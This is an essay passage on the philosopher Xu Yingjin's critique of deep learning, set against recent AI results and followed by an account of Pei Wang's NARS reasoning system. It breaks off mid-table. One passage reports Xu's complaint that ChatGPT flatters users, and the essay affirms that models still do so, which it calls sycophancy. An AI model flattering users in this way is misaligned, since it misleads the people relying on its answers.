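# Xu Yingjin's philosophy of AI and critique of deep learning

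## Who Xu Yingjin is and why he thinks machines could be intelligent

Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾, born in Shanghai in 1978) is a Chinese philosopher of artificial intelligence and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. He came to the subject from studying Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher whose later work ties the meaning of words to the way people use them. Unlike many readers of Wittgenstein, who conclude that talk of thinking machines is confused, Xu holds that people could in principle build an intelligent machine. But he thinks the AI industry is going about it the wrong way, and that the deep-learning systems behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek will not lead there.

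### Career and books

Xu has spent nearly all his working life at Fudan, according to Fudan University's faculty page, *Yingjin Xu*. He received his doctorate there in 2004, became a lecturer the same year, was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Notre Dame in 2007–08, and has been a full professor since 2013. His dissertation, on Wittgenstein's middle period and phenomenology (the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it), won a national prize. On the Berggruen Institute's page *Yingjin Xu*, which marks his win in the institute's 2024 essay competition, he says he has worked on AI since 2006 and describes himself as the philosophical representative of a Chinese-language campaign for "small-dataism", which opposes building AI on ever larger stores of data. He also works on Japanese philosophy, and the thinkers he studies include Nishida Kitaro and Watsuji Tetsuro,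 according to Shanghai Forum's *Xu Yingjin*. He applies this interest to AI in a 2025 paper in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, which uses Miki Kiyoshi's theory of imagination to criticize language models.

Xu made his name in the field with *Mind, Language and Machine* (2013), a dialogue between Wittgenstein's philosophy and the philosophy of AI. *Cognitive Prejudice* and *Contextual Modeling* followed in 2015, and *How Can Materialists Speak of Norms* in 2017. He has also written *Fifteen Lectures on the Philosophy of AI* (《人工智能哲学十五讲》) and *How to Teach AI to Speak Human Language* (《如何教人工智能说人话》, Commercial Press, 2023). His 2025 paper on whether language models can share human values, *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, refers readers to the 2023 book for a report on how ChatGPT handled inventive uses of Chinese measure words. The arguments discussed below come from his journal articles,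 not his books. The article closest in theme to the 2023 book is Xu and Chen (2022), *人工智能如何“说人话”？* ("How can AI speak human language?"), which Xu wrote with Chen Meng, then a doctoral student at Fudan.

### Two ways of building AI

Xu and Chen define AI as the discipline that uses computer technology to simulate all or part of human intelligence. They divide it into a rule-based tradition and a statistical one.

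In the rule-based tradition, programmers write the machine's knowledge in symbols, along with rules for drawing conclusions from it. Xu and Chen's example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of around 1970, which worked in a miniature world of toy blocks described in logical notation. A rule in such a program might be that a block can move only if nothing stands on it. The machine can handle the situations its programmers foresaw, but few others.

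A neural network, the main tool of the statistical tradition, starts with no such list of rules. It consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is an adjustable constant. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Engineers then show the network an example, say a photograph of a face, and compare its output with the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error E, and changes each one slightly in the direction that makes E smaller:

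new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. After many repetitions the network labels faces correctly, including faces that were not in its training data, although nobody has programmed in a definition of a face. Deep learning applies this procedure to networks with many layers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in the TLS (2025) that for decades neither tradition came close to human performance outside narrow tasks such as chess or spotting spam. That changed with deep learning, around 2010.

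Language models also go through a much larger stage called pretraining. The system works through a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, predicts each next piece, and adjusts its weights when the prediction is wrong. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Xu illustrates this with Chinese phrases. "Eat rice" (吃饭) and "drink tea" (喝茶) are very common, "eat tea" (吃茶) appears occasionally, and "drink rice" (喝饭) almost never does, so the system learns to predict "tea" after "drink". Developers then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

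Xu's standard is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the wide and changing range of tasks that people handle. A program that only translates does not meet it, however good the translations are. Xu and Chen compare such a program to a human translator who can translate a text but cannot then explain in their own language what it was about.

### Behaviourism and functionalism

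Behaviourism, one of two doctrines about the mind that recur throughout Xu's writing on AI, holds that psychologists should describe observable stimulus and response and leave inner processes aside. For example, a psychologist can train a rat to press a lever whenever a lamp lights up by giving it food if it presses and an electric shock if it does not. After enough rounds the rat presses reliably, and the psychologist never had to consider what was going on in its head. Xu thinks deep learning repeats this procedure in digital form, and much of his case against language models rests on this claim.

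Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. When a woman sees rain through the window and picks up her umbrella, her belief that it is raining is whatever state the sight of rain caused in her and that, together with her wish to stay dry, led her to pick it up. If she wanted to get wet, the same belief would lead her to go out without it. A table that pairs rain with umbrellas therefore doesn't capture the belief, because the belief's effect on her behavior depends on her other mental states.

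Because the definition mentions roles but not materials, functionalists have generally been open to the idea of machine minds. If circuits can fill the role of a belief, they can have that belief. In the 2025 paper, Xu recommends functionalism as a better guide to designing AI than behaviourism, but says he is not claiming it has no faults. He sets aside two standard objections. One is that a description of causal roles seems to leave out the felt quality of experience, such as what pain is like. The other is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols to symbols and produces fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot amount to understanding.

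Xu had already discussed the Chinese room in a 2018 paper in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, where he considered what happens if the room's language is Japanese. According to the abstract, this change makes the room a harder test for existing language software, because many Japanese expressions depend on the speaker's bodily situation. He adds there that the test has little bearing on whether machine intelligence is possible at all, which he treats as a metaphysical issue. He can therefore argue that a particular method fails without concluding that machine intelligence is impossible, which matters for the rest of his work.

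### Does Wittgenstein rule out thinking machines?

Xu works hardest to answer an objection from within his own specialism to "Strong AI", the thesis that a programmed machine could in principle have real intelligence. In 1933 Wittgenstein told his students that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. An invention could settle the early nineteenth-century question of whether a machine could liquefy a gas, but no invention could settle whether 3 has a colour, because that question breaks the rules for using its own words. Readers still interpret Wittgenstein this way. According to the notice for Nuno Venturinha's lecture *Wittgenstein on AI and Religious Belief* at the University of Bergen, Wittgenstein forcefully rejects machine thought in sections 359 and 360 of the *Philosophical Investigations*.

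Stuart Shanker built these scattered remarks into an argument in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (2002 edition). He begins with Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and justified the design by comparing it with a person doing sums. Each of the person's "states of mind" corresponds to one configuration of the machine. Shanker attacks the comparison but not the mathematics. His argument is roughly as follows.

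1. Calculation is subject to norms. A result is correct or incorrect, and a person who calculates can appeal to the rule to justify it.
2. Signs have this standing only because people also use them outside mathematics. That 25 × 20 = 500 settles what 25 shares at $20 each are worth. Without such uses the equation would be a pattern, fit for wallpaper.
3. A mechanism, taken by itself, merely passes from one physical arrangement to another. Wittgenstein imagined a calculating machine that had come into existence by accident, and an animal that walks over its keys and brings up the product of 25 and 20.
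4. So the machine does not calculate in the full sense, though people may calculate with it. This is how Shanker explains Wittgenstein's odd remark that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate".
5. Turing's results about what machines can compute therefore lend no support to the claim that minds are mechanisms.

Another argument concerns psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how minds happen to work. Wittgenstein rejected it, as Gottlob Frege had before him, because people often reason badly and this doesn't make the laws of logic any less valid. Shanker devotes a chapter to what he calls the resurgence of psychologism. If AI researchers mistake rules of reasoning for facts about mental machinery, the same objection applies to their work.

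Xu (2016), in *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?*, calls this the most systematic version of the Wittgensteinian case against AI and sets out to refute it. He disputes each of its three supports: Wittgenstein's own statements, the role of rule-following in language, and the supposed alliance between AI and psychologism. He wants to read Wittgenstein as friendly to AI rather than hostile to it.

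An earlier paper shows more clearly how the friendly version works in practice. Xu (2014), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Wittgenstein’s On Certainty?*, turns to Wittgenstein's last notes, about things that nobody ordinarily doubts, such as that the earth existed long before one's own birth. Xu takes from them the engineering advice that a good design must respond to context and leave most such truisms unrepresented, because a system that stores great numbers of them will be bulky and slow. He then judges three existing approaches by that standard: a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, reasoning with probabilities, and neural networks. Xu could hardly use Wittgenstein in this way if he thought "a machine thinks" was on a par with "3 is green". Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, also doubts the supposed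 enmity, and reads Turing himself as a broadly Wittgensteinian thinker.

Shanker's argument looks weakest between its third and fourth steps. A human brain, taken by itself, also only passes from one physical state to another. On Wittgenstein's own account, a person's pencil marks are a calculation because of their place in a practice of buying, measuring and correcting. The accidental machine has no place in that practice. A machine that took part in it, accepted correction and gave reasons for its answers would be a different case, and the story of the animal on the keys does not rule it out. Shanker himself sketches a similar reply for Turing, in which people judge from behaviour whether other people think, so there is no reason in advance to refuse the same criteria to a machine, and whether it thinks becomes an empirical question.

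Xu would still need to show that a machine can participate in the practice and not just be an instrument that participants use. Xu and Chen favour systems that can revise what they have stored, such as Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS, but this flexibility is not enough, because a mechanism that changes its own rules is still a mechanism. Refuting Shanker would also establish only that Wittgenstein's philosophy leaves room for thinking machines. A reader could accept that and still side with Searle, whose argument does not depend on Wittgenstein and is not refuted in Xu's 2025 paper. The 2016 paper is best read as removing one obstacle to Strong AI, not as proving it true.

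### Speech as the mark of intelligence

Xu and Chen propose a test for intelligence based on the ability to speak, which they define as exchanging thoughts flexibly through a shared vocabulary and grammar. They consider this ability both necessary and sufficient for intelligence.

To show that language is sufficient for intelligence, Xu and Chen imagine aliens who land on Earth and hold a productive two-hour conversation in English, Chinese and Japanese. Nobody would have grounds to deny that they were intelligent. To show that language is also necessary, they imagine that the aliens stay silent in orbit. People would still have to credit them with a language, because no species could build a spacecraft without the division of labour that language makes possible. The language need not be a human one, so Xu and Chen treat Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation,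 as at most a sufficient condition for intelligence.

They expect the objection that this neglects the body, since an intelligent creature must first be able to move about, feel heat and avoid danger. They answer that speech has bodily preconditions and also reveals them. They cite the line in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* that one cannot talk of ice to a summer insect. If a conversation about ice fails, the partner has probably never felt cold. Inferring understanding from bodily movement works less well, since no professor can tell from a student's movements whether the student has understood Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*.

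This test has since become awkward for Xu. When he and Chen submitted the article in January 2021, translation, speech recognition and chat were mostly separate products, and they thought it unlikely that the three would be combined in the foreseeable future. Single models now do all three. A leading language model of 2026 could hold the aliens' side of the conversation for two hours in all three languages, and could also discuss Kant. In *Prejudice Against Robots Should Be Discarded*, an undated comment in a Fudan publication, Xu said it would be shocking if robots could beat people at open-ended questions, and they now do on many such questions.

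Xu has not concluded that language models are intelligent. He and Chen had already described language technology built on big data as reflecting human intelligence the way the moon reflects sunlight, and the 2025 paper criticises the models for what is missing between input and output. But the people who met the aliens judged them by their conversation, much as a behaviourist would, without looking inside them. To hold that machine intelligence is possible but that deep learning is the wrong way to achieve it, Xu has to explain why fluent speech is enough to show intelligence in the aliens but not in the models. That explanation has to come from how the models produce their words.

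## Why Xu thinks deep learning cannot produce general intelligence

Xu argues that trainers get fluent sentences out of a language model much as psychologists get a rat to press a lever. They correct the output until it suits them, and nobody designs the process that produces it. Xu makes this case most fully in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek and alignment (the problem of making AI act according to people's intentions or values).

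1. Behaviourists shape conduct with stimulus, reinforcement and punishment, and treat whatever lies between stimulus and response as a black box.
2. Engineers train neural networks the same way. A mismatch with the desired output is a punishment that triggers a change in the weights, and a match is a reward.
3. Behaviourism cannot explain the variety of things people think and say in response to a single stimulus, because that variety comes from what each person already knows.
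4. Pretraining does not repair this. It turns the whole internet into a "super laboratory" and leaves the black box as it was.
5. People will change a belief because of one or two telling cases, while a language model registers only what has statistical weight.
6. A general intelligence must be able to learn from telling cases as people do.
7. So research on AGI has to leave language models behind.

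### Chomsky's objection and the calligrapher

The third premise comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* did much to end behaviourism's dominance in psychology. Skinner had suggested that a painting might control the response "Dutch". Chomsky pointed out that a viewer might also say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low. A behaviourist can say that each remark responds to a different property of the painting, but can identify the property only after hearing the remark, so the theory cannot predict what the viewer will say.

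Xu replaces the painting with a piece of Chinese calligraphy. Emperor Huizong, who ruled Song China in the early twelfth century, wrote in a thin, wiry script called "slender gold", and Emperor Zhangzong of the Jin dynasty later copied it well enough to confuse experts. A trainer could teach an animal to press a button marked "slender gold" whenever it sees the script. A calligrapher looking at the same sheet may think that Huizong was a fine artist and a hopeless ruler, that Wang Xizhi's style is more worth learning, or that the sheet attributed to Huizong is really by Zhangzong. To have the last thought, the calligrapher must remember that Zhangzong imitated the script, and a description of stimulus and response leaves out that memory.

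Xu concedes that a language model may well give the same answer, that Zhangzong could have written the piece, if the two emperors' names occur together often enough in its training text. But he says the internet may not hold enough text linking them, whereas a calligrapher can make the connection from very little, because people take an interest in cases that have no statistical significance. He explains this partly by trust, since a report from a trusted source, such as a father or a teacher, can outweigh many reports from elsewhere. Pretraining, as Xu describes it, discards the information about who said what.

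In their 2022 article, Xu and Chen agreed with Chomsky that people must share some structure prior to experience, since anyone of normal intelligence can learn any language. But they rejected his theory of universal grammar, in which people are born with a switch for every grammatical feature. They argued that if Chinese speakers already had the switches for Japanese, they would not find it so hard to learn. This objection is weak because Chomsky's theory is mainly about how children acquire a first language. Xu and Chen think the shared structure is instead a small set of ways to combine simple signs.

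### Does training settle what is inside?

The comparison with Skinner in the second premise is loose. In pretraining, the algorithm only measures how much probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and nobody rewards the model. Engineers use rewards later, when they train the model to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and the comparison is fair for that stage.

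In an analogy from April 2023, Xu misdescribes how neural networks are trained. In Xu (2023), *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The They', self-deception and chat software"), he imagines a foreigner learning kung fu at the Shaolin temple from a master who shares no language with him. The pupil tries a move, the master smiles or hits him, and the pupil guesses again. Xu thinks a neural network guesses in the same way, only much faster. But the network does not have to guess blindly, which would never work with billions of weights, because backpropagation calculates which way to change each one.

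Xu could drop the analogy and keep his main point, that engineers adjust these systems by their outputs without specifying their internal organisation. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the systems lack such organisation. Natural selection also works only on results. Animals whose behaviour let them reproduce passed on their genes, however their minds worked, and that process produced the human mind, including the memory and association that Xu accuses behaviourists of ignoring.

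Researchers can investigate how a trained network is organised. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network of the same general type as ChatGPT to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves with no description of the board. They could nevertheless read from its internal activity which squares held which discs, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predictions changed to fit the new position. A board of 64 squares is far simpler than a calligrapher's memory. But functionalism, which Xu himself recommends, defines a mental state only by the role it plays, so it does not exclude states produced by training.

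Xu also makes a more modest complaint, that mainstream AI researchers don't much care what fills the black box. An engineer who designs the parts and their connections knows better what the system contains. That is a reason to prefer designing AI this way, and a good one if safety matters, but it doesn't show that deep learning can't produce general intelligence.

### Learning from a single case

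Xu's claim that models lack long-term memory relies on a press report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time, and so could not retain the first hundred pages of a novel while processing the next hundred. The figure was out of date when he published it. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), enough for *War and Peace*, and other leading developers have since offered models that accept as much.

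A model can also learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. Google's researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers. It then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Likewise, one sentence about Zhangzong's imitations in the prompt should be enough for a current model to doubt that a work attributed to Huizong is his, even if its training text never connected the two men. The prompt can also name the sentence's source, so a model can give a museum curator more weight than an anonymous post. Even pretraining preserves more information about sources than Xu supposes, because much of the text on the web names its author or quotes people by name, and a model predicts a curator's next words better if it takes into account that a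 curator is writing.

Xu has a point, though, about what a model retains permanently. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends heavily on how many documents in its pretraining data are relevant to that question. A model loses what it picks up from its context window once that window is gone, unless the developer stores notes for it to reread, whereas a curator fooled once by Zhangzong stays suspicious for life. The fifth premise is therefore roughly right about training but wrong about what a trained model can do with a new fact.

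### The complaints of 2021 to 2023

The behaviourism argument grew out of earlier complaints about particular systems. Xu and Chen listed four in the article they submitted in January 2021:

- Programs for translation, speech recognition and chat did not combine.
- Language software had no connection to research on reasoning and common sense, or to a body.
- It worked only by "exploiting" human intelligence, since people had written everything it learned from.
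- It coped badly with puns, metaphor and irony, and with dialects and small languages that have little text online.

Current models combine those three functions and also reason well enough to prove theorems, though most have no body. The Kalamang result counts against the complaint about small languages, and DeepSeek did well when Xu asked it about a novelist's figurative use of a measure word.

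The charge of exploitation has held up better. Xu and Chen overstated it when they said such technology could hardly work without the internet, because anyone can now download a model and run it offline. But models are still trained mostly on human writing, and Xu later extended the charge to the labour of the people who rate their answers. In April 2023 he cited a report in *Time* that OpenAI's contractor paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour for this work.

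That April paper is his harshest on ChatGPT. He describes ChatGPT as an old idea, the chatbot, combined with deep learning, and attributes its success to sheer spending rather than scientific innovation. Xu says it mechanises what Martin Heidegger called *das Man*, "the they", the anonymous public whose opinions people repeat instead of thinking for themselves. He argues that its hurried raters approve conventional answers, the company builds in its own political outlook, the training data are always out of date, and the program flatters its users by adjusting to what they say. He suggests that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, it would have marked Copernicus wrong forever.

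Xu takes the idea of bad faith from Jean-Paul Sartre, who used it to describe how people hide their own freedom from themselves. Sartre's example is a café waiter who acts as if he could never be anything but a waiter. Xu fears that people who rely on ChatGPT will do something similar with their judgement when they half-notice that an answer is wrong but accept it because the machine gave it.

This warning to users doesn't depend on the models being bad, and may become more pressing as they improve. But as an argument about what the models can do, it relies on the assumption that a statistical system must treat the majority view as correct. Pretraining doesn't work that way, because to predict text well, a model has to learn what dissidents and cranks write as well as what everyone else writes. Raters and company policy do narrow the range of views a model expresses afterwards, and models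 still flatter users, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

Xu also proposed a new Turing test, in which a program has the intelligence of a human writer if and only if its dialogue can reveal a character's struggle with self-deception. On 17 February 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar in Shakespearean style. Its Brutus, a pre-Christian Roman, hoped Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven and blamed the murder on forces he could not resist. When Xu asked directly why Brutus had killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook political reasons, which it had not used in the scene. Xu then added a love rivalry as a second motive. This time Brutus announced that his love had gone beyond country and politics, and Caesar had to point out the contradiction. In Xu's own version, Brutus insists that the woman has nothing to do with it and loses his temper when Caesar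 says her name.

Xu's scene is clearly better, but he wrote one entry and was the only judge of both, and he tested one early model on one day. Wu Chengcheng (2025), in *哲学家会被取代吗？* ("Will philosophers be replaced?"), describes a fairer trial by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and mixed its answers to ten questions with Dennett's own. Even experts on Dennett could not reliably tell the model's answers from his.

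Xu predicted that later versions of ChatGPT would also fail his test. He argued that deep learning takes its training text in short passages, so a system could never relate two distant sentences of *War and Peace* or list the characters in a novel new to it. Million-token context windows have removed that obstacle.

### Innovation and the mathematics of 2026

Later in 2023, Xu wrote more favorably about ChatGPT. In Xu (2023), *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT, which lacks the ability to build knowledge graphs"), he recommends it as a research adviser, citing his Fudan colleagues' experience. The computational biologist Sun Siqi asked it how to improve AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structure. ChatGPT named two kinds of protein that AlphaFold 2 handles poorly, those made of several chains and those that interact with cell membranes. It also proposed a way to extend AlphaFold 2 to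 RNA, which was similar to the plan Sun's own team had made.

The same colleague asked ChatGPT how much a company made this year if it made 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year. ChatGPT answered once that the company had lost 2 million and once that it had made 8 million. Xu says this is because ChatGPT has no "knowledge graph", or map of how facts relate, and so cannot tell which ones are irrelevant. He compares it to a tribal chief who has watched a visitor assemble a motorcycle thousands of times and can copy every step without knowing how the engine works.

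From this he concluded that ChatGPT could not make real discoveries, because these often require someone to redraw the map. Expecting such innovation from ChatGPT, he wrote, was like climbing a tree to catch fish. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which he says mathematicians treated as a problem in algebra until Taniyama Yutaka connected it with elliptic curves in 1955, which led to Andrew Wiles's proof. (Taniyama in fact linked elliptic curves to modular forms. Gerhard Frey connected elliptic curves to Fermat's theorem in the 1980s.)

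AI was doing this kind of work within three years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the "unit distance" problem, and Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Xu had credited Taniyama with the same step. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs.

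The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another paper settled a problem about quantum computing that Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most specialists expected. A machine that could only repeat "the they" would be unlikely to produce that result. In December djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, described AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, had settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

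Xu could answer that a behaviourist method should work best in mathematics, since a proof is either right or wrong and a trainer can reward it accordingly. That might explain why the success came there first, but the success still counts against the claim that a system of this kind cannot fundamentally reshape a field.

Moshkovitz found the paper in the October release almost unreadable without AI help, with earlier work named for no clear reason and citations that were often irrelevant. This would not have surprised Xu. In *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where is our 'face' in the age of ChatGPT?", 2023), he had complained that ChatGPT's training hides the individuals who supplied its knowledge, and that this damages a scientific culture in which reputation matters.

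### Everyday work, data and cost

The models have done less well on other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. These results fit Xu's 2023 advice that researchers should know a field well before they rely on ChatGPT's help in it, since they have to check its reasoning and pick out the important points in its long answers. But the results do not show why the models fell short, so they are not evidence for Xu's diagnosis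 in particular.

Xu's complaint about the resources deep learning needs is stronger. He says that pretraining GPT-3 took more than 10,000 graphics processors, months of computing and 570 terabytes of text. The text figure is a thousand times too high, since OpenAI reported 570 gigabytes after filtering. Even so, the model learned from about 300 billion tokens, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Using a trained model is much cheaper than training one. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000.

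Wu names Xu among the critics of this reliance on big data and uses Edmund Husserl's phenomenology to defend the reliance. Husserl held that people perceive and judge everything within a "horizon" of things already given, including a familiar world that nobody has to think about. Wu argues that someone who seems to learn from a single example is drawing on a huge store of background, so human "small data" is not small. On this view, a calligrapher can suspect Zhangzong from one clue because they have spent years looking at scripts and reading about emperors. Wu still thinks ChatGPT lacks creativity and any motive of its own because it has no sense of time. It can retrieve what it has stored, but nothing in the store prompts it to act.

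Wu's argument weakens Xu's contrast between the calligrapher and the model, because pretraining may do for the model what those years did for the calligrapher. But the argument does not explain why the model needs thousands of times more words than a child, who builds up a horizon with the help of sight, touch and whatever evolution has supplied. A neural network with cameras and a body might learn from as few words as a child does if most of the difference comes from the senses, but Xu has a better reason to look for a different design if it comes from the way the mind is organised.

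## The alternative: functional architectures and Pei Wang's NARS

Xu thinks the organisation of the mind matters most. In the 2025 paper he asks for a mind built, in line with functionalism, from distinct faculties that affect one another. He cares most about long-term memory. A memory records what happened to one system, including accidents, so two systems built to the same plan would gradually diverge in how they think. Memory also affects what a system sets out to do, as with the calligrapher who remembers Zhangzong. Xu grants that language models imitate part of human working memory through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. But he finds nothing in them like the memories a person keeps for decades.

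A large memory is useful only if an agent can find the right item in it at the right moment. Philosophers of AI call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. In 2012, Xu was already recommending Pei Wang's reasoning system, NARS, as a solution.

### The frame problem

The frame problem began in 1969 as a technical problem for John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were trying to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. A program stores the facts that an object is red and in the house, along with rules for what painting and moving do. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because no rule says that moving an object doesn't change its colour. Programmers could add that rule, but with M actions and N properties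 they would need almost M × N such rules. Logicians have since found workable ways to state a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

Philosophers took up a harder version of the problem: how a robot can know which of its countless beliefs to reconsider after an action without going through them all. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup's location changes, and so does the location of any spoon in the cup, but the teapot stays where it was. Telling the robot to check only the relevant beliefs doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. If it is making tea, it needs to know that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to know that the shelf is clear. Jerry Fodor argued that in principle anything could turn out to be relevant.

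Xu and Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, published a paper on this in *Synthese* in 2012. They define relevance by the inferential links among an agent's acquired beliefs that help it retrieve information and make decisions when it has too little knowledge and time. They reject several existing approaches because none adequately accounts for those limits.

Relevance logic requires a conclusion to have something to do with its premises, so a contradiction no longer implies every sentence. But it still permits thousands of inferences and does not rank them. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. This requires prior probabilities and, if there are many beliefs, a great deal of calculation. Xu and Wang make the same complaint about description logics, which arrange concepts in formal hierarchies.

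Wang (2011) also objects to Bayesianism, arguing that a single number can express a degree of belief but lacks the information needed to revise it. A coin that has landed heads once in two tosses and a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in two thousand both get 0.5, although one more toss should matter far more for the first. Bayesians can correctly answer that a full probability distribution over the coin's bias records the difference, but using one again requires the priors and the calculation.

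### How NARS works

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is built on the assumption that knowledge and resources are always insufficient. Its processing power and storage are fixed, problems can arrive at any moment and must be answered in time, and new information may contradict its existing beliefs. The system is "non-axiomatic" because every belief remains open to revision.

NARS stores beliefs as statements that link two terms. The basic link is inheritance, so "robin → bird" means that a robin is a kind of bird. From this and "bird → animal", the system deduces "robin → animal". It also draws less certain conclusions, such as weakly inferring from "robin → bird" and "robin → singer" that birds are singers. *DriftScript* (2026), a paper presenting a programming language for NARS agents, describes nine levels of the logic. The higher levels add if–then statements, sequences in time,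 goals and self-monitoring.

NARS limits what it considers in two ways. First, these inferences combine only statements that share a term, so a belief about robins is never combined with a belief about tax law unless something connects them. Second, tasks, which may be questions, goals or new pieces of information, compete for processing time according to their priority. In every short cycle the system selects a task, usually one with high priority, pairs it with a related belief, applies a rule and stores the conclusion. Items that stop being useful lose priority, and when memory is full the system discards those with the lowest. The system can therefore give its best answer so far at any time. If the robot used NARS, moving the cup would bring up beliefs about the cup and whatever is closely linked to it. The robot might overlook the spoon, as people also do.

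Every statement also carries a truth value made of two numbers, which Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* defines as follows:

f = w⁺/w  c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the positive part of it. Frequency, f, is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence, c, compares the evidence so far with a fixed amount of future evidence, k, which is usually 1. After one black raven, "ravens are black" has f = 1 and c = 0.5. After a hundred, f is still 1 and c is 0.99, and no finite number of ravens brings c to 1. Confidence also indicates how far the frequency could soon move: with k = 1, the next raven will leave f between w⁺/(w + 1) and (w⁺ + 1)/(w + 1), an interval of width 1 − c.

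In classical logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to confirm it. In NARS, only ravens count as evidence for or against the statement, so the shoe is irrelevant. The definitions also need no prior probabilities. *PLN and NARS* (2024) stresses this advantage in comparing NARS with a system based on probability.

NARS calculates a conclusion's f and c from those of its premises. If two premises both have f = 1 and c = 0.9, a deduction from them has c = 0.81, while the guess about singing birds has only c = 0.45. With k = 1, one inductive step never produces more than c = 0.5, the equivalent of a single piece of evidence.

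Wang writes in his course notes for *Artificial General Intelligence* at Temple University that the logic avoids the frame problem because it never tries to specify an action's conditions and consequences completely. This resolves the 1969 problem, but it is a weaker answer to the philosophers' version. Fodor objected to this kind of answer because limited resources explain why a reasoner must ignore most of what it knows, but not how it picks out the part that matters. NARS does at least have a mechanism for picking, but researchers can find out whether it picks well among millions of beliefs only by building a system that large.

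There is some reason to doubt that competition among tasks is enough to keep the number of inferences manageable. In *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025), the Stockholm psychologist Robert Johansson proposes a new way for NARS to form relations, but he allows the system to form them only when it carries out an action. He chose this sensible restriction to keep the number of inferences from exploding.

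### One victory and Zhang Fei's change of mind

Xu's test case for belief revision comes from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. In Xu's telling, the general Zhang Fei thinks the strategist Kongming is a simple countryman until Kongming defeats an enemy army with fire at Xinye. (In the novel, an earlier fire at Bowang wins him over.) Xu asks how AI could imitate a man who changes his mind after one battle, and recommends NARS partly because its rules adjust a belief in response to a counterexample.

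He does not work the example through, but Wang's formulas allow it. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose Zhang Fei begins with four negative cases on "Kongming can command", and the victory counts as six positive ones. Wang holds that evidence from separate sources should be added together, so the pooled belief rests on ten cases, six of them positive. The last column combines f and c into an expectation, c(f − ½) + ½, which some versions of NARS use to choose what to act on.

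| Evidence | w⁺ | w | f | c | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the battle | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
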